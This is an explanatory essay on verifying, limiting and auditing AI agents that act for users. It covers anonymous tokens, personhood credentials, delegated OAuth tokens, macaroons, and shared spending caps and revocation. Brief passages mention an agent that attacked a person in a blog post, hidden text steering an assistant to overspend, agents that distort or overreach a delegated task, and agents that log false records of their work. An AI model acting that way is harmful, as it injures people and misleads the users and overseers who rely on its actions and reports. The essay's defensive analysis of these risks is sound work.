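Private certifiers can also do their job badly. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and without checks, nothing deterred them from applying. A list of trusted agents could attract untrustworthy operators in the same way.

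Cloudflare has a different conflict of interest. It sells site owners tools to block or charge agents, and it also decides which agents count as verified. According to Observer, Prince presented the company on its November 2026 earnings call as a broker between AI companies and the sites they crawl. A broker that certifies one side of the market could favour operators that pay through its own system. There is no evidence that Cloudflare has done so, but outsiders would find such favouritism hard to detect.

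Galilee and colleagues reply that Web Bot Auth and the related standards are open to anyone, that site owners can choose other suppliers, and that Cloudflare is "one option, not the whole stack". This answers the objection to the signature, because a ticket site can fetch an operator's key and check the signature without involving Cloudflare. It doesn't answer the objection to the list, which is powerful because so many sites follow it by default. An operator that Cloudflare rejects may approach each of those sites separately, but in practice it can't persuade them all.

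It would help if the company published its criteria, gave reasons for each refusal and allowed appeals to someone outside the company. Chan and colleagues suggest subjecting certifiers to outside oversight and requiring them to disclose how they reach their decisions. Small operators should also be able to qualify without meeting a traffic threshold, perhaps by leaving a deposit that they lose if their agents misbehave.

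The three-token scheme gives Ana another way to get her assistant access, because her identity provider vouches for her and the site has less need to know the operator. But if Google were her only provider and closed her account, her assistant would lose its credentials everywhere at once. South and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on a central provider and suggest portable, signed credentials as an alternative or a supplement. The ticket site could accept one from her bank or her government as readily as a token from Google, so no single provider could block her assistant by refusing to vouch for her.

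## Can an agent be accountable without revealing who its user is?

A credential from Ana's bank might get her assistant into the ticket site, but it would probably carry her name. People can look at seat maps, news articles and medical advice without telling a site who they are. If her assistant has to prove whose agent it is on every site it visits, it leaves a record of each errand, and sites can link those errands by comparing their records.

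Such a record can reveal more than a browsing history does. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares someone who visits several airline websites with someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out, though no airline needs to know all of that.

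Several arrangements let a site serve a user without knowing her legal name. If she is anonymous, the site can't tell that two visits came from the same person. A pseudonym lets it recognise her without knowing who she is. The ticket site might list Ana as customer 7031 and a newspaper might list her as reader 52, so each can suspend her but they can't combine their records. Under identity escrow, a third party holds her name and discloses it only under conditions set in advance, such as a court order.

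A site can't ordinarily count the visits of someone it doesn't recognise, but cryptographers have found a way to limit what one person does while keeping that person anonymous.

### Signing a number without seeing it

Privacy Pass is a protocol for anonymous tokens that dates from 2018, when its purpose was to spare users of the Tor privacy browser from endless CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how the operator of an agent could use it to limit each of its customers:

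1. Ana logs in to the company that runs her assistant. The company checks that she still has some of her allowance left, for example 100 tokens an hour, and lets her software request a token from an issuer.
2. Her software picks a long random number, disguises it with a second random number and sends the result to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number with its private key.
4. Her software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and its signature make up the token.
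5. The assistant sends the token to the ticket site. The site checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number before.

An example with small numbers shows how the software removes the disguise. Suppose a signature on a number is valid if cubing the signature and dividing by 55 leaves that number as the remainder. Ana's software wants a signature on 8 and picks 2 as the disguise. It multiplies 8 by the cube of 2 to get 64, divides by 55, and sends the issuer the remainder, 9. The issuer replies with 4, which is a valid signature on 9 because the cube of 4 is also 64. The software divides 4 by 2 and gets 2, a valid signature on 8. The issuer has seen 9 and 4, while the ticket site sees 8 and 2.

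In general, if $m$ is the number, $r$ the disguise, $e$ the public exponent (3 in the example) and $d$ the issuer's secret one, then

$$(m\,r^{e})^{d}\cdot r^{-1}\equiv m^{d}\pmod N$$

In real keys, $N$ is about 600 digits long, so nobody without the secret exponent can produce the signature. Even if the issuer and the site compare their records, the numbers don't show which token went to Ana. But her anonymity still depends on how many people received tokens. If the issuer served only three people that day, the site knows she is one of those three.

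### Building in a count

The simplest way to allow Ana 100 requests is to issue her 100 tokens. Each token adds about half a kilobyte of data, and the issuer can't cancel the ones she still holds if her agent misbehaves. Two newer designs, both still under discussion at the IETF, replace the 100 tokens with one credential.

Anonymous Credit Tokens store a balance inside the credential. The site must not see the balance, or it could give Ana an unusual one, such as 1,847, and recognise her by it next time. Her software instead supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the balance is high enough without revealing anything else. The site then deducts credits for the request and returns an updated credential. It can deduct more for a suspicious request, or end her access by not returning a credential.

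Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials allow a fixed number of uses at each site, and an agent can make several of them at once. The site needs to notice if someone tries to exceed that number. It can do so with a value that the user's software has to calculate in a set way:

$$\nu=F(s,\ \text{site},\ \text{period},\ i),\qquad 1\le i\le n$$

Here $s$ is a secret inside Ana's credential, $i$ numbers her uses, and $F$ is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know $s$. A zero-knowledge proof shows that she calculated $\nu$ correctly. If the ticket site allows two purchases per sale, she can produce only two values for each sale. A third purchase would have to repeat one of them, and the site would refuse it. Another site gets different values and can't match them to the ones she gave the ticket site. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) uses a simpler form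 with one value per period. If a site allowed only one value and never started a new period, that value would become a lasting pseudonym.

These credentials take more computing than plain tokens. In Cloudflare's tests, a server needed 0.74 milliseconds to check one use of a rate-limited credential. At 20,000 requests a minute, a ticket site would use about 15 seconds of processor time each minute, or a quarter of one processor's capacity. That seems manageable for a shop, but it might be a heavy addition for a site that serves mostly cached pages.

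### What PACT and MoLE guarantee

In June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Cloudflare said the tokens would prove "that a human is in the loop", but the technical design offers a weaker guarantee.

Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes a system in which companies that already know a user vouch for them to sites that don't. Suppose Ana pays for a VPN. Her VPN provider, the "anchor", gives her browser an endorsement. When she or her assistant first visits the ticket site, the browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential with a starting balance. The site learns that an anchor it trusts has vouched for her, but not which one. If it could tell that the endorsement came from a clinic's website, for instance, it would learn that she had been there.

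An anchor may rely on a subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing. These are hard to obtain in bulk, so they can support a rate limit, but none shows that a person is present. Schlesinger and colleagues' *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026), the more formal version of the design, states that a site can't tell from the credential whether Ana or her agent is using it. If the agent breaks the rules, the site reduces Ana's balance, so she bears the consequences without giving her name. An operator can also act as an anchor for its own agents, which lets sites treat those agents separately.

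MoLE doesn't limit each person to one credential. If someone can make $X$ requests before losing a credential, $E$ endorsements let them make $XE$ requests in total. With five endorsements and 120 requests on each, Ana could make 600. That limit may be enough to protect a server, but it wouldn't enforce a two-ticket allowance.

Sites cannot yet rely on either PACT or MoLE. MoLE grew out of a PACT workshop in May 2026, according to Schlesinger (2026). Its July drafts describe the protocols as not final, and the section on measuring how much abuse comes through each anchor is still a placeholder. According to Biometric Update, Cloudflare said in November that it would deploy MoLE as the standards mature but gave no dates. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a separate system for limiting bots without linking a request to its sender.

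### One credential per person

A two-ticket allowance needs a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person who has only one credential from that issuer, without showing who she is. World ID, from Tools for Humanity, is the best-known attempt. Its AgentKit lets a user's agent draw on it. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* describes how this works for Browserbase's cloud browsers:

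1. The user has her iris scanned once by a device called the Orb, to confirm that she hasn't enrolled before.
2. She registers the address of a digital wallet in AgentBook, a registry on a blockchain that links wallets to verified people.
3. Before each browser session, her agent signs a message with that wallet. The message names the address it wants to use and soon expires.
4. Browserbase checks the signature and the registry, then gives the agent a browser that companies filtering out bots recognise.

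An agent without this proof still gets an ordinary browser if it pays. The proof shows that a verified person registered the wallet, but not that the person approved a particular purchase or still controls the agent. AlexaBlockchain reports that, according to World's developer documents, sites can count use per person, so all of one person's agents share an allowance.

A wallet also gives less privacy than the site-specific values described above. If Ana's agent signs with the same wallet at ten sites, all ten can recognise it. Browserbase also allows payments from that wallet, which leave a public trail on the blockchain. The wallet doesn't reveal Ana's name, but it serves as a pseudonym that links her activity across sites, and one delivery address could connect her name to all of it.

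World's ordinary checks also vary in strength. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists a selfie, a government ID and the Orb scan, and each company decides which to require. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity has said that AI quickly made selfies unreliable as evidence. World claims more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. There is no comparable figure for how many have used AgentKit to send out an agent.

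| System | What the site can rely on | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | An issuer that the site trusts approved this visitor | In wide use, including on Apple devices since 2022 |
| PACT and MoLE | A trusted anchor vouched for the visitor, whose balance is high enough | Drafts |
| AgentKit | A person verified by the Orb registered this wallet | Beta, with some live integrations |

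### Borrowed credentials and missing ones

A person can verify herself honestly and then sell the use of her credential. If a reseller pays 50 people €20 each to buy two tickets apiece, and makes €50 on every ticket, he spends €1,000 on the buyers and makes €5,000 on the tickets. The site's records show 50 real people within their limits. Each personhood credential costs the reseller more than an email address would, but someone with no other use for her credential may accept €20. The site could print names on the tickets and check them at the door, but the buyers would then lose their anonymity.

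The same problem arises if someone steals an anchor's private key, because the thief can then produce as many endorsements as they like. MoLE hides which anchor vouched for each visitor, so a site might notice the surge in endorsements but not know which anchor to stop trusting.

Many people will have no suitable credential. Mozilla says they would fall back on CAPTCHAs, new accounts or existing logins, which would leave them no worse off than today. I expect that to hold only while such people make up a large share of visitors, since a shop gains little from improving a route that few customers use. Schlesinger and colleagues try to keep these fallbacks usable by having browsers sometimes withhold a credential they have, so that sites must keep working without one. A further objection to the Orb is that Ana has to travel to a scanner and can't change her irises as she could a leaked password.

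The main dispute about PACT is over the power of issuers. rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objects that the announcement left open who may issue tokens. It compares PACT with Web Environment Integrity, a proposal Google abandoned in 2023 that would have let sites check which software and device a visitor used. Mozilla answers that any website may become an anchor and each site chooses which anchors to accept. This settles who may issue endorsements, but an endorsement that no popular site accepts is worthless, and Mozilla concedes that cautious sites could create a new set of gatekeepers. Cloudflare has proposed a good test for such systems: whether anyone in the world could still build their own device or browser and get onto the web. It wrote that "we should stop" if that cannot be preserved.

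Anonymity can also make a wrongful penalty harder to challenge. If one company manages credentials for many sites, a penalty on one site would reduce Ana's access to all of them. If she complained, the company couldn't look up her history to find the mistake, because the design prevents it from linking her requests.

### When a victim needs a name

An anonymous token lets a site stop someone but, unlike identity binding, doesn't let anyone find out who they are. If GitHub had required one from MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, it could have cut off the agent's credential. Shambaugh would still have had nobody to ask for a correction or to sue. A court order wouldn't have helped him either, because MoLE's privacy protections are meant to hold even if anchors and sites pool their records.

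With escrow, Ana's software would also attach her name in encrypted form, along with a proof that the name is genuine, and an escrow company could decrypt it only if a court agreed. Splitting the key so that two organisations had to cooperate would reduce the risk of abuse. Even so, thieves might steal the keys, or a government might add new grounds for disclosure after people had enrolled. Those risks are hard to justify when someone is just reading a page, but easier to justify when an agent can injure a stranger who will need compensation.

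How much a user should disclose therefore depends on whether cutting off access would be an adequate remedy.

| Action | Main risk | Suitable disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages or viewing seat maps | Too many requests | Anonymous token with a limit |
| Voting, or buying in a two-per-person sale | One person takes several shares | Anonymous proof of uniqueness, with a value specific to the site |
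| Editing a wiki or reporting bugs | Repeated poor work | Lasting pseudonym on that site |
| Letting an unsupervised agent publish or sell to strangers | Someone is harmed and needs a remedy | Pseudonym, with the name in escrow |
| Transferring money or opening medical records | Theft or exposure of private data | Name known to the bank or clinic |

The fourth row covers only accounts that a host knows to be automated, not everyone who publishes.

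Several rows apply to Ana's errand. Her card company has to know her name, and the ticket site may need it too if the venue checks names at the door, but her assistant can still look at seat maps anonymously. The site might still connect those visits to her order through the timing of the requests or their network address, since the tokens hide neither.

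## What happens to authority when one agent hands work to another?

Ana's assistant could look at seat maps anonymously, but for her purchase it leaves that job to another company's agent. It then hands the payment to a third agent. The second and third agents both contact a ticket site on behalf of Ana, who has never dealt with either of them.

The checks each receiver can make depend on what the sender passes along. The table covers a case in which every company signs its agents' requests and Ana has signed a mandate with her €200 limit.

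| Handover | What the receiver can verify | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ana to her assistant | Her login | That nobody else is using her account |
| Assistant to search agent | Which operator sent the task | That a customer asked for it |
| Search agent to ticket site | Which company runs the search agent | Whose errand it is on |
| Assistant to payment agent | Ana's signature on the limit | That she would want these seats |
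| Payment agent to ticket site | The payment agent's identity and Ana's limit | How the agents chose the seats |

The sender also needs to check the receiver's identity. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent that sends a patient's treatment details to an insurer's agent. If neither can authenticate the other, an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name, or the insurer could reject genuine ones out of caution. Similarly, Ana's assistant needs to check that it is giving her payment details to the company it meant to hire.

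### Acting as Ana or acting for her

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020), the standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes two ways an agent can use someone else's authority. In the first, impersonation, the payment agent presents a token that identifies only Ana, so the ticket site can't tell the agent from Ana. The token can still be limited to one purchase or a few minutes. Impersonation is convenient because the site doesn't have to change anything, but if the agent orders the wrong seats, the site's records will show that Ana ordered them.

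Under delegation, the payment agent appears under its own identity and the token shows that it represents Ana. The site can then suspend the agent without suspending her. A delegated purchase could go like this:

1. The assistant already has a token for Ana's ticket-site account. It passes this token to the payment agent.
2. The payment agent sends it to the site's authorisation server, together with a second token that proves its own identity. It also states where it wants to use the new token and which permissions it needs.
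3. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. Ana's token may name who is allowed to act for her, in which case the server can check the payment agent against it.
4. The server issues a new token, which may allow less than the old one and expire sooner. In one of the standard's examples, it lasts one minute.

If the payment agent leaves out the token that identifies it, the result can only be impersonation.

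The new token names Ana as the person represented and the payment agent as the current actor. The payment agent's entry contains another entry for the assistant, the previous actor. If the payment agent passed the job on, the server could add another layer, so the token can hold a full history of who handed the task to whom.

However, a service that receives the token must ignore the earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. If the ticket site had banned the assistant's operator, it couldn't refuse a request because of that ban once the payment agent became the current actor. The standard also lets the server leave the actors out of the token, and it doesn't require the new token to have narrower permissions than the old one.

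It also doesn't require the server to check that the two tokens came from the same errand. A dishonest intermediary might therefore combine genuine tokens from different errands and obtain a signed record of a handover that never took place. Naming the permitted actors in Ana's token would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a permitted actor may be working on several errands at once.

Engineers have proposed stricter rules in two Internet-Drafts. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, object that services have no common method for preserving or validating the history across several exchanges. They define six, which differ partly in how much of the history each service sees. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the more basic problem that different kinds of token don't represent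 the actor consistently. The April version of McGuinness's draft was due to expire on November 1.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Token exchange relies on a server to narrow each permission, whereas a macaroon is a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced the design in *Macaroons* (2014). Passing on a narrower permission that the recipient can't widen is called attenuation.

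A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a code that protects them. The codes form a chain:

$$s_0=H(k,\text{identifier}),\qquad s_i=H(s_{i-1},\text{caveat}_i)$$

Here $k$ is a secret key known only to the ticket site, and $H$ is a keyed hash, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Ana's search would use the chain as follows:

1. The site issues a macaroon for Ana's account with the caveat "this concert only". It gives the assistant the caveat and the code $s_1$.
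2. The assistant adds "view seat maps only" and calculates $s_2$ from $s_1$ and the new caveat. It passes the search agent both caveats and $s_2$, but keeps $s_1$ to itself.
3. The search agent asks for a seat map and presents the macaroon. The site recalculates the codes from its secret key, compares the last one with $s_2$, and checks the request against both caveats.

If the search agent deleted "view seat maps only", it would need $s_1$ to make the rest of the macaroon valid, and it can't work backwards from $s_2$. It also can't cancel a caveat by adding a looser one, because every caveat must hold. If the assistant sets a ceiling of €200 and the payment agent adds one of €500, the ceiling remains €200. In general, if $P_i$ is the set of requests allowed after $i$ caveats and $C_i$ is the set that satisfies the latest one, then

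$$P_i=P_{i-1}\cap C_i\subseteq P_{i-1}$$

A caveat can also require proof from another service. The assistant could make the payment agent's macaroon valid only with a fresh confirmation from Ana's bank. The ticket site could verify that confirmation without any relationship with the bank, but the assistant would need one to set up the caveat.

Only the service with the secret key can check an ordinary macaroon, so the payment agent can't tell whether the one it receives is genuine until it tries to use it. Birgisson and colleagues outline a version with public keys that would solve this. Adoption has been another problem. In a talk on macaroons, Madden (2024) listed the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them.

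Attenuation guarantees that a permission never grows, but the assistant still decides how far to shrink it. Zhou and Zhang's CAPMAS system chooses a scope based on the meaning of the task, then enforces it with macaroons. If the chosen scope is too broad, the macaroons will still enforce it. In the FORTIS benchmark, models often picked more powerful tools than their work required.

### Passing on the whole token

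The easiest way to get a sub-agent working is to give it the token the assistant already has. The search agent can then buy tickets, although it only needs to look at them. It also reads more text written by strangers than the other two agents, so it is the most likely to come across hidden instructions.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent must never pass on its full authority. They propose using tokens based on macaroons or a similar design to restrict what it passes on. In their example, a sub-agent gets read-only access to one project folder in Google Drive. They would also limit which permissions an agent may grant to others, because an agent that is competent at a task may still be bad at judging which agents to trust.

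Token exchange doesn't always solve this problem, because it doesn't cancel the original token. If the assistant gives Ana's token to a payment agent, which then exchanges it for a narrower one, the payment agent has both. The assistant should get the narrower token first and pass on only that. Another remedy is for a custodian to keep the credentials, as in SUDP, a system Zhou and Zhang describe. The custodian checks that the user approved an operation and carries it out itself, so the agent has no credentials to forward.

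Ana could also limit how many times her authority can be passed on. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes depth-bounded delegation, which lets authority pass through at most $K$ steps. If only one step is allowed, the assistant can delegate to the payment agent, but the payment agent can't delegate to anyone else. This limit is easy to get around, because the payment agent could take orders from a fourth agent and make the requests itself, and those requests would look normal to the site. Group delegation requires several people to approve, which might suit a family booking that both parents pay for.

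None of these remedies helps much when the site doesn't issue tokens that an agent can narrow. An agent in Ana's logged-in browser uses her session cookie. If the assistant gives the search agent that cookie, the site will let the search agent do whatever Ana's session allows, even if she signed a much narrower limit. In reply to a proposal for tracing agents' actions, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which at least one step uses a cookie or API key.

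### Crossing a company boundary

Suppose the payment company places the order under its own account without naming Ana. The ticket site then has one customer buying thousands of tickets, and it can't apply a limit of two per person. If Ana complains about her seats, the site can't connect her to the order unless the payment company helps.

A signed record of the chain would keep her in it, but the site would still have to decide whether to believe that record. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (Internet-Draft, August 2026) considers an agent from company A that uses a service at company B. B has to judge authority that A issued, usually without a prior agreement. Often B has only A's assurance that nobody along the way widened the permission. The draft therefore calls for authority that can only narrow at each step and that any recipient can verify from end to end.

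Even with such proof, a dishonest operator could invent a customer and sign a valid set of limits for her. The site would still need a reason to trust the operator, or a signature from Ana that it could trace to a real person.

Companies may also want to hide parts of the chain. The search company may not want the assistant's operator to know which supplier it uses, since the operator could then hire that supplier directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check the work of the one it hired and send a signed report up the chain. The assistant would then check that the search company had inspected the supplier's agent, instead of inspecting that agent itself.

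That arrangement gives the search company a reason to approve poor work, because a bad report would reflect on its choice of supplier. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an outside body certify that the company checks work properly. They would also hold each agent responsible for all the work it accepted, including the parts it passed on.

Their review of four existing protocols, published in February 2026, found gaps in all of them.

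| Protocol | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | A uniform way to use tools and log the calls | A built-in way to narrow access, and rules for long chains |
| Agent2Agent | A way to find agents, assign tasks and follow their progress | A check that a task marked "completed" really is, and a standard place for a chain of signatures |
| Agent Payments Protocol | A signed limit on spending, and a record of who authorised it | A check on the quality of the work, and a way to hold back payment until it passes |
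| Universal Commerce Protocol | A common way for agents and shops to find products and complete sales, with proof that payments were authorised | Ready-made support for tasks other than buying and selling |

### When the errand changes in the retelling

Permissions and signatures can stay valid through every handover while the task itself changes. Suppose Ana asks for two seats together, for at most €200 in total, with a clear view. The assistant asks the search agent for "two good seats under €200". The search agent finds two at €95 each, eleven rows apart. The payment agent checks the total against Ana's mandate and buys them. Every agent has stayed within its permissions, but Ana doesn't get the seats together that she asked for.

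An error rate that seems tolerable in one agent may be too high in a chain. If we assume that each rewording keeps a given condition 95% of the time, the condition survives three rewordings about 86% of the time. If Ana set six conditions and agents lost them independently, all six would survive all three rewordings only about 40% of the time ($0.95^{18}$).

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to pass on such mistakes because models carry out most requests that don't break a firm rule. They call this range of unquestioned requests a "zone of indifference", a term borrowed from the study of organisations. When a request is ambiguous, they want the agent to stop and question whoever sent it, or ask a person. The search agent might ask whether the seats have to be together, and the assistant could answer from Ana's original message.

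Too many questions would defeat the purpose, so the researchers would reserve interruptions for uncertain or important steps. If an agent fails at a reversible task, such as drawing up a shortlist, the assistant can give it to another agent. A purchase that Ana can't cancel should wait until she answers.

Their other remedy is to delegate only work that the delegating agent can check. If a task is too vague, the agent divides it until each part has a test. Ordinary code can confirm that two seats are next to each other in the same row and within €200. But Ana would have to judge for herself whether the view is "clear", unless the site publishes reliable information about each seat.

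*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a framework but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often agents distort a task or how many distortions these checks would catch. Sharma and colleagues tested services that checked requests against the user's original instruction. Their results offer some indirect support for passing on the user's own words, but the tests measured how well services recognised bad requests, not how often agents garble a task when handing it over. The method also requires every service to receive Ana's instruction, including details that some of them don't need.

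### Hardy's billing file

An agent with little authority may also ask one with more to act for it. Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Customers of Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, used a shared compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Tymshare let the compiler write to its own directory to record statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory.

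The compiler also let each customer name a file for debugging notes. One customer named the billing file. He didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It was supposed to use Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging notes, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two, and the rules kept growing.

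Hardy preferred capabilities, which combine the name of a thing with permission to use it. A customer who wanted debugging notes would have to give the compiler a capability for the file to write them in. He couldn't give it one for the billing records because he wouldn't have one.

A payment agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose it can charge the stored cards of 5,000 customers. If the search agent could order a payment just by naming customer 7031, it would gain a power nobody had given it. The payment agent should require a token or mandate for that purchase and use only the authority it contains. A macaroon can serve as the token because the search agent can't create one with more power than it already has.

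The rule about earlier actors in token exchange makes this failure harder for the ticket site to stop. The site sees the payment agent as the current actor and has to ignore the weaker agent that came before it, so the payment agent has to do the checking itself.

Capabilities don't help when the requester has the authority and misuses it. If hidden text steers the assistant to the €195 seats, the mandate it sends to the payment agent is genuine and covers the purchase. For sensitive work, Tomašev and colleagues would grant permission only when an agent needs it, only for that task and, where appropriate, only after a person has approved. The approval step would protect Ana if she checked the order carefully first.

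### Four logs of one purchase

If Ana disputes the purchase, someone has to find out which agent made the mistake. The assistant's operator may have recorded the purchase as task 88, the search company as job A17, the payment company as transaction 5521 and the ticket site as an order. If the payment company handles 3,000 purchases an hour, about 50 happen each minute, so the time alone won't identify hers.

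In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a proposal to the IETF, Kühlewind (2026) argues that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened but offer no common way to connect what the user wanted, who delegated to whom, what each agent was allowed to do and what it did. The proposal would define a shared format for these records and a way to pass a reference from one company to the next, so Ana's four logs could all contain the same reference.

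*Agent Auditing Architecture*, a related IETF draft from May 2026, is meant to let an investigator reconstruct the full path from a user's intention to the final action, even when the chain of agents changes along the way. It would add receipts so that others could verify the records. A later version on the IETF site lists financial transactions by agents as a use case.

On July 6, the IETF declined a request for a session on AUDIT, according to the document's history, but one took place at its San Francisco meeting in November. Flanagan's later account of the meeting also describes a debate between two IETF groups, one working on authorisation and the other on identifying software. They discussed the difference between identifying a program and identifying one running copy of it. If an agent creates a sub-agent, a service may need to know about the agent, the sub-agent or both, or only that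 the sub-agent has permission.

She thinks deciding what information to pass on will be at least as hard as building the mechanisms. A reference that connects Ana's four logs after a dispute could also let the four companies combine their records when there is no dispute. A new reference for each errand would stop them from linking one purchase to the next, but they could still piece together everything about each errand.

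Shared records also depend on honest entries. If the search company records that its agent compared 40 listings when it read only three, a signature proves who made the entry and that nobody has changed it since. To catch the lie, an investigator would need evidence from someone else, such as the ticket sites' logs of which pages the agent opened.

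## Do spending caps, rate limits and revocation hold across many agents?

Even complete and accurate logs would only show Ana afterwards that her agents had overspent together. Suppose the concert is selling out, so her assistant sends three sub-agents to different ticket sites and gives each a copy of her permission to spend €200. No copy allows more than the original, so this follows the rules of attenuation, but together the three can spend €600. If each of them gives copies to three more agents, those nine can spend €1,800.

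Rate limits multiply in the same way if each agent gets the full allowance of 120 requests an hour.

The agents can't solve this by watching their own spending more carefully. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes two agents that share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing. Neither sees what the other is doing, so each can validly spend 6, and together they spend 12. Someone has to be responsible for the total. Ana's card company could do this if every agent pays with the same card.

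Writing a spending limit into a token isn't enough to enforce it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that one proposed identity protocol for agents puts a dollar ceiling in each token but leaves it to other software to add up what the agents spend.

### Dividing the cap

The simplest remedy is to divide the money instead of copying the limit. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives a rule for doing so. If an agent has a budget of $B$, spends $c$ itself and gives its sub-agents budgets $b_1,\ldots,b_n$, then

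$$c+\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\le B$$

If every agent that delegates follows this rule, and each stays within its own budget, the total can't exceed €200 however long the chain gets. Software can check the planned division before any agent starts work.

The drawback is that three equal shares come to about €66 each, so no sub-agent could buy a pair of tickets for €190, although Ana has enough money. For a single purchase, it is probably best for the assistant to give one agent the whole €200 and let the other two search but not buy.

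Division works better for small, frequent actions. The assistant could give each of the nine agents ten of the 120 requests and keep the remaining 30 for agents that run out. Each agent would then need to contact the assistant only once every ten requests, and idle agents could hold at most 90 unused requests.

### When two agents read the same balance

A shared counter avoids stranding money, because any agent can use whatever is left. Every agent must be able to reach the counter before it acts, though, and a simple version can still fail:

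1. Agent A finds seats for €190 and reads the balance, which is €200.
2. Agent B finds seats for €180 and reads the balance before A has paid. It also sees €200.
3. A pays and records that €10 is left.
4. B pays and records that €20 is left.

Ana has spent €370, and the counter shows €20 remaining. Both agents checked the balance, but it changed between B's check and B's payment.

To prevent this, an agent can reserve the money before spending it. In an atomic reservation, the counter checks the balance and deducts the amount in one step that no other agent can interrupt. Once A has reserved €190, only €10 is available, so B can't buy. If A's purchase fails, the €190 goes back into the balance.

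Blackburn and colleagues describe a payment system called the Authority Protocol. In their example, two requests for $4,000 arrive together when an agent has $5,000 left in its monthly budget. The system handles them one at a time, reserving money for one and refusing the other. The successful request gets a credential that works once, for that exact payment, and expires within seconds or minutes. Blackburn and colleagues report no tests of the system.

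Khan (2026) tested reservation in *Token Budgets* with three sub-agents that each tried to make one paid call to an AI model at the same time. Each call cost 23 units, but the software had estimated 31.

| How the sub-agents shared the cap | Cap | Calls made | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked a shared balance, then made the call | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Reserved the estimated cost first | 60 | 1 | 23 |
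| Received equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Received equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Reservation prevented overspending but was more cautious than necessary. Two calls would have cost 46 units, within the cap, but their estimates totaled 62, which exceeded it. Equal shares of 20 were too small for even one call. Khan ran each version 30 times and found the same pattern each time, but the settings left little to chance, so the runs are closer to one demonstration of each method than to 30 independent trials.

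Khan also compiled a catalogue of budget problems in agent software, including 63 confirmed overruns. Eleven entries describe the race condition in which several agents check the same balance. The catalogue draws on public bug reports, so it shows that these problems recur but not how common they are.

Reserving money before a purchase is easier for tickets than for AI model calls, because Ana's agents know the price of a seat before they buy it, while the cost of a model's answer depends on its length. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what calls actually cost, so a company that pays for its model calls in advance would have to set aside a lot of extra money.

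### A payment that nobody confirms

Overspending can still happen if the system releases a reservation too early. Suppose agent A reserves €190, sends an order and gets no reply. After a minute, the assistant treats the order as failed and returns the money to the balance. Agent B then buys seats for €180. The first site was only slow, and it now completes A's order, so Ana has paid €370.

A longer wait makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. As Zhu and Wang explain, the sender can't tell an order that never arrived from one whose confirmation got lost. They would keep the money reserved until the site confirms the sale, or confirms that it has no such order and will reject it if it arrives later. If the site never answers, the €190 stays locked. The Authority Protocol similarly requires payment software to find out what happened before it tries again.

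Zhu and Wang tested a small prototype by stopping its processes at awkward moments, such as after a payment but before the reply, and it stayed within budget in all ten test cases. Their checking software also detected a deliberately faulty version that returned money after a timeout. The prototype didn't move budgets between separate agents' records, which a chain of companies would need to do.

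They also prove that a shared budget can't remain fully available when agents lose contact with one another. If two agents can both spend the last €10 without communicating, they may spend it twice. An agent that has to work offline therefore needs its own share in advance, even if some of that share goes unused.

### How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

Ana may want to stop her agents altogether, perhaps because a friend has given her tickets. Withdrawing a permission before it expires is called revocation, and it takes effect at a site only when the site receives notice of it. A site that validates tokens offline checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so it accepts a revoked token until the token expires.

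If $n$ agents each make $v$ actions a minute and their tokens last $T$ minutes, the number of actions they can take after the withdrawal is at most

$$N=nvT$$

Nine agents making two actions a minute with ten-minute tokens can take up to 180 more actions after their permission is withdrawn. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) adds the time it takes for notice of the withdrawal to reach the token issuer. If the notice arrives a minute late, the issuer may renew tokens during that minute, which raises the maximum to 198.

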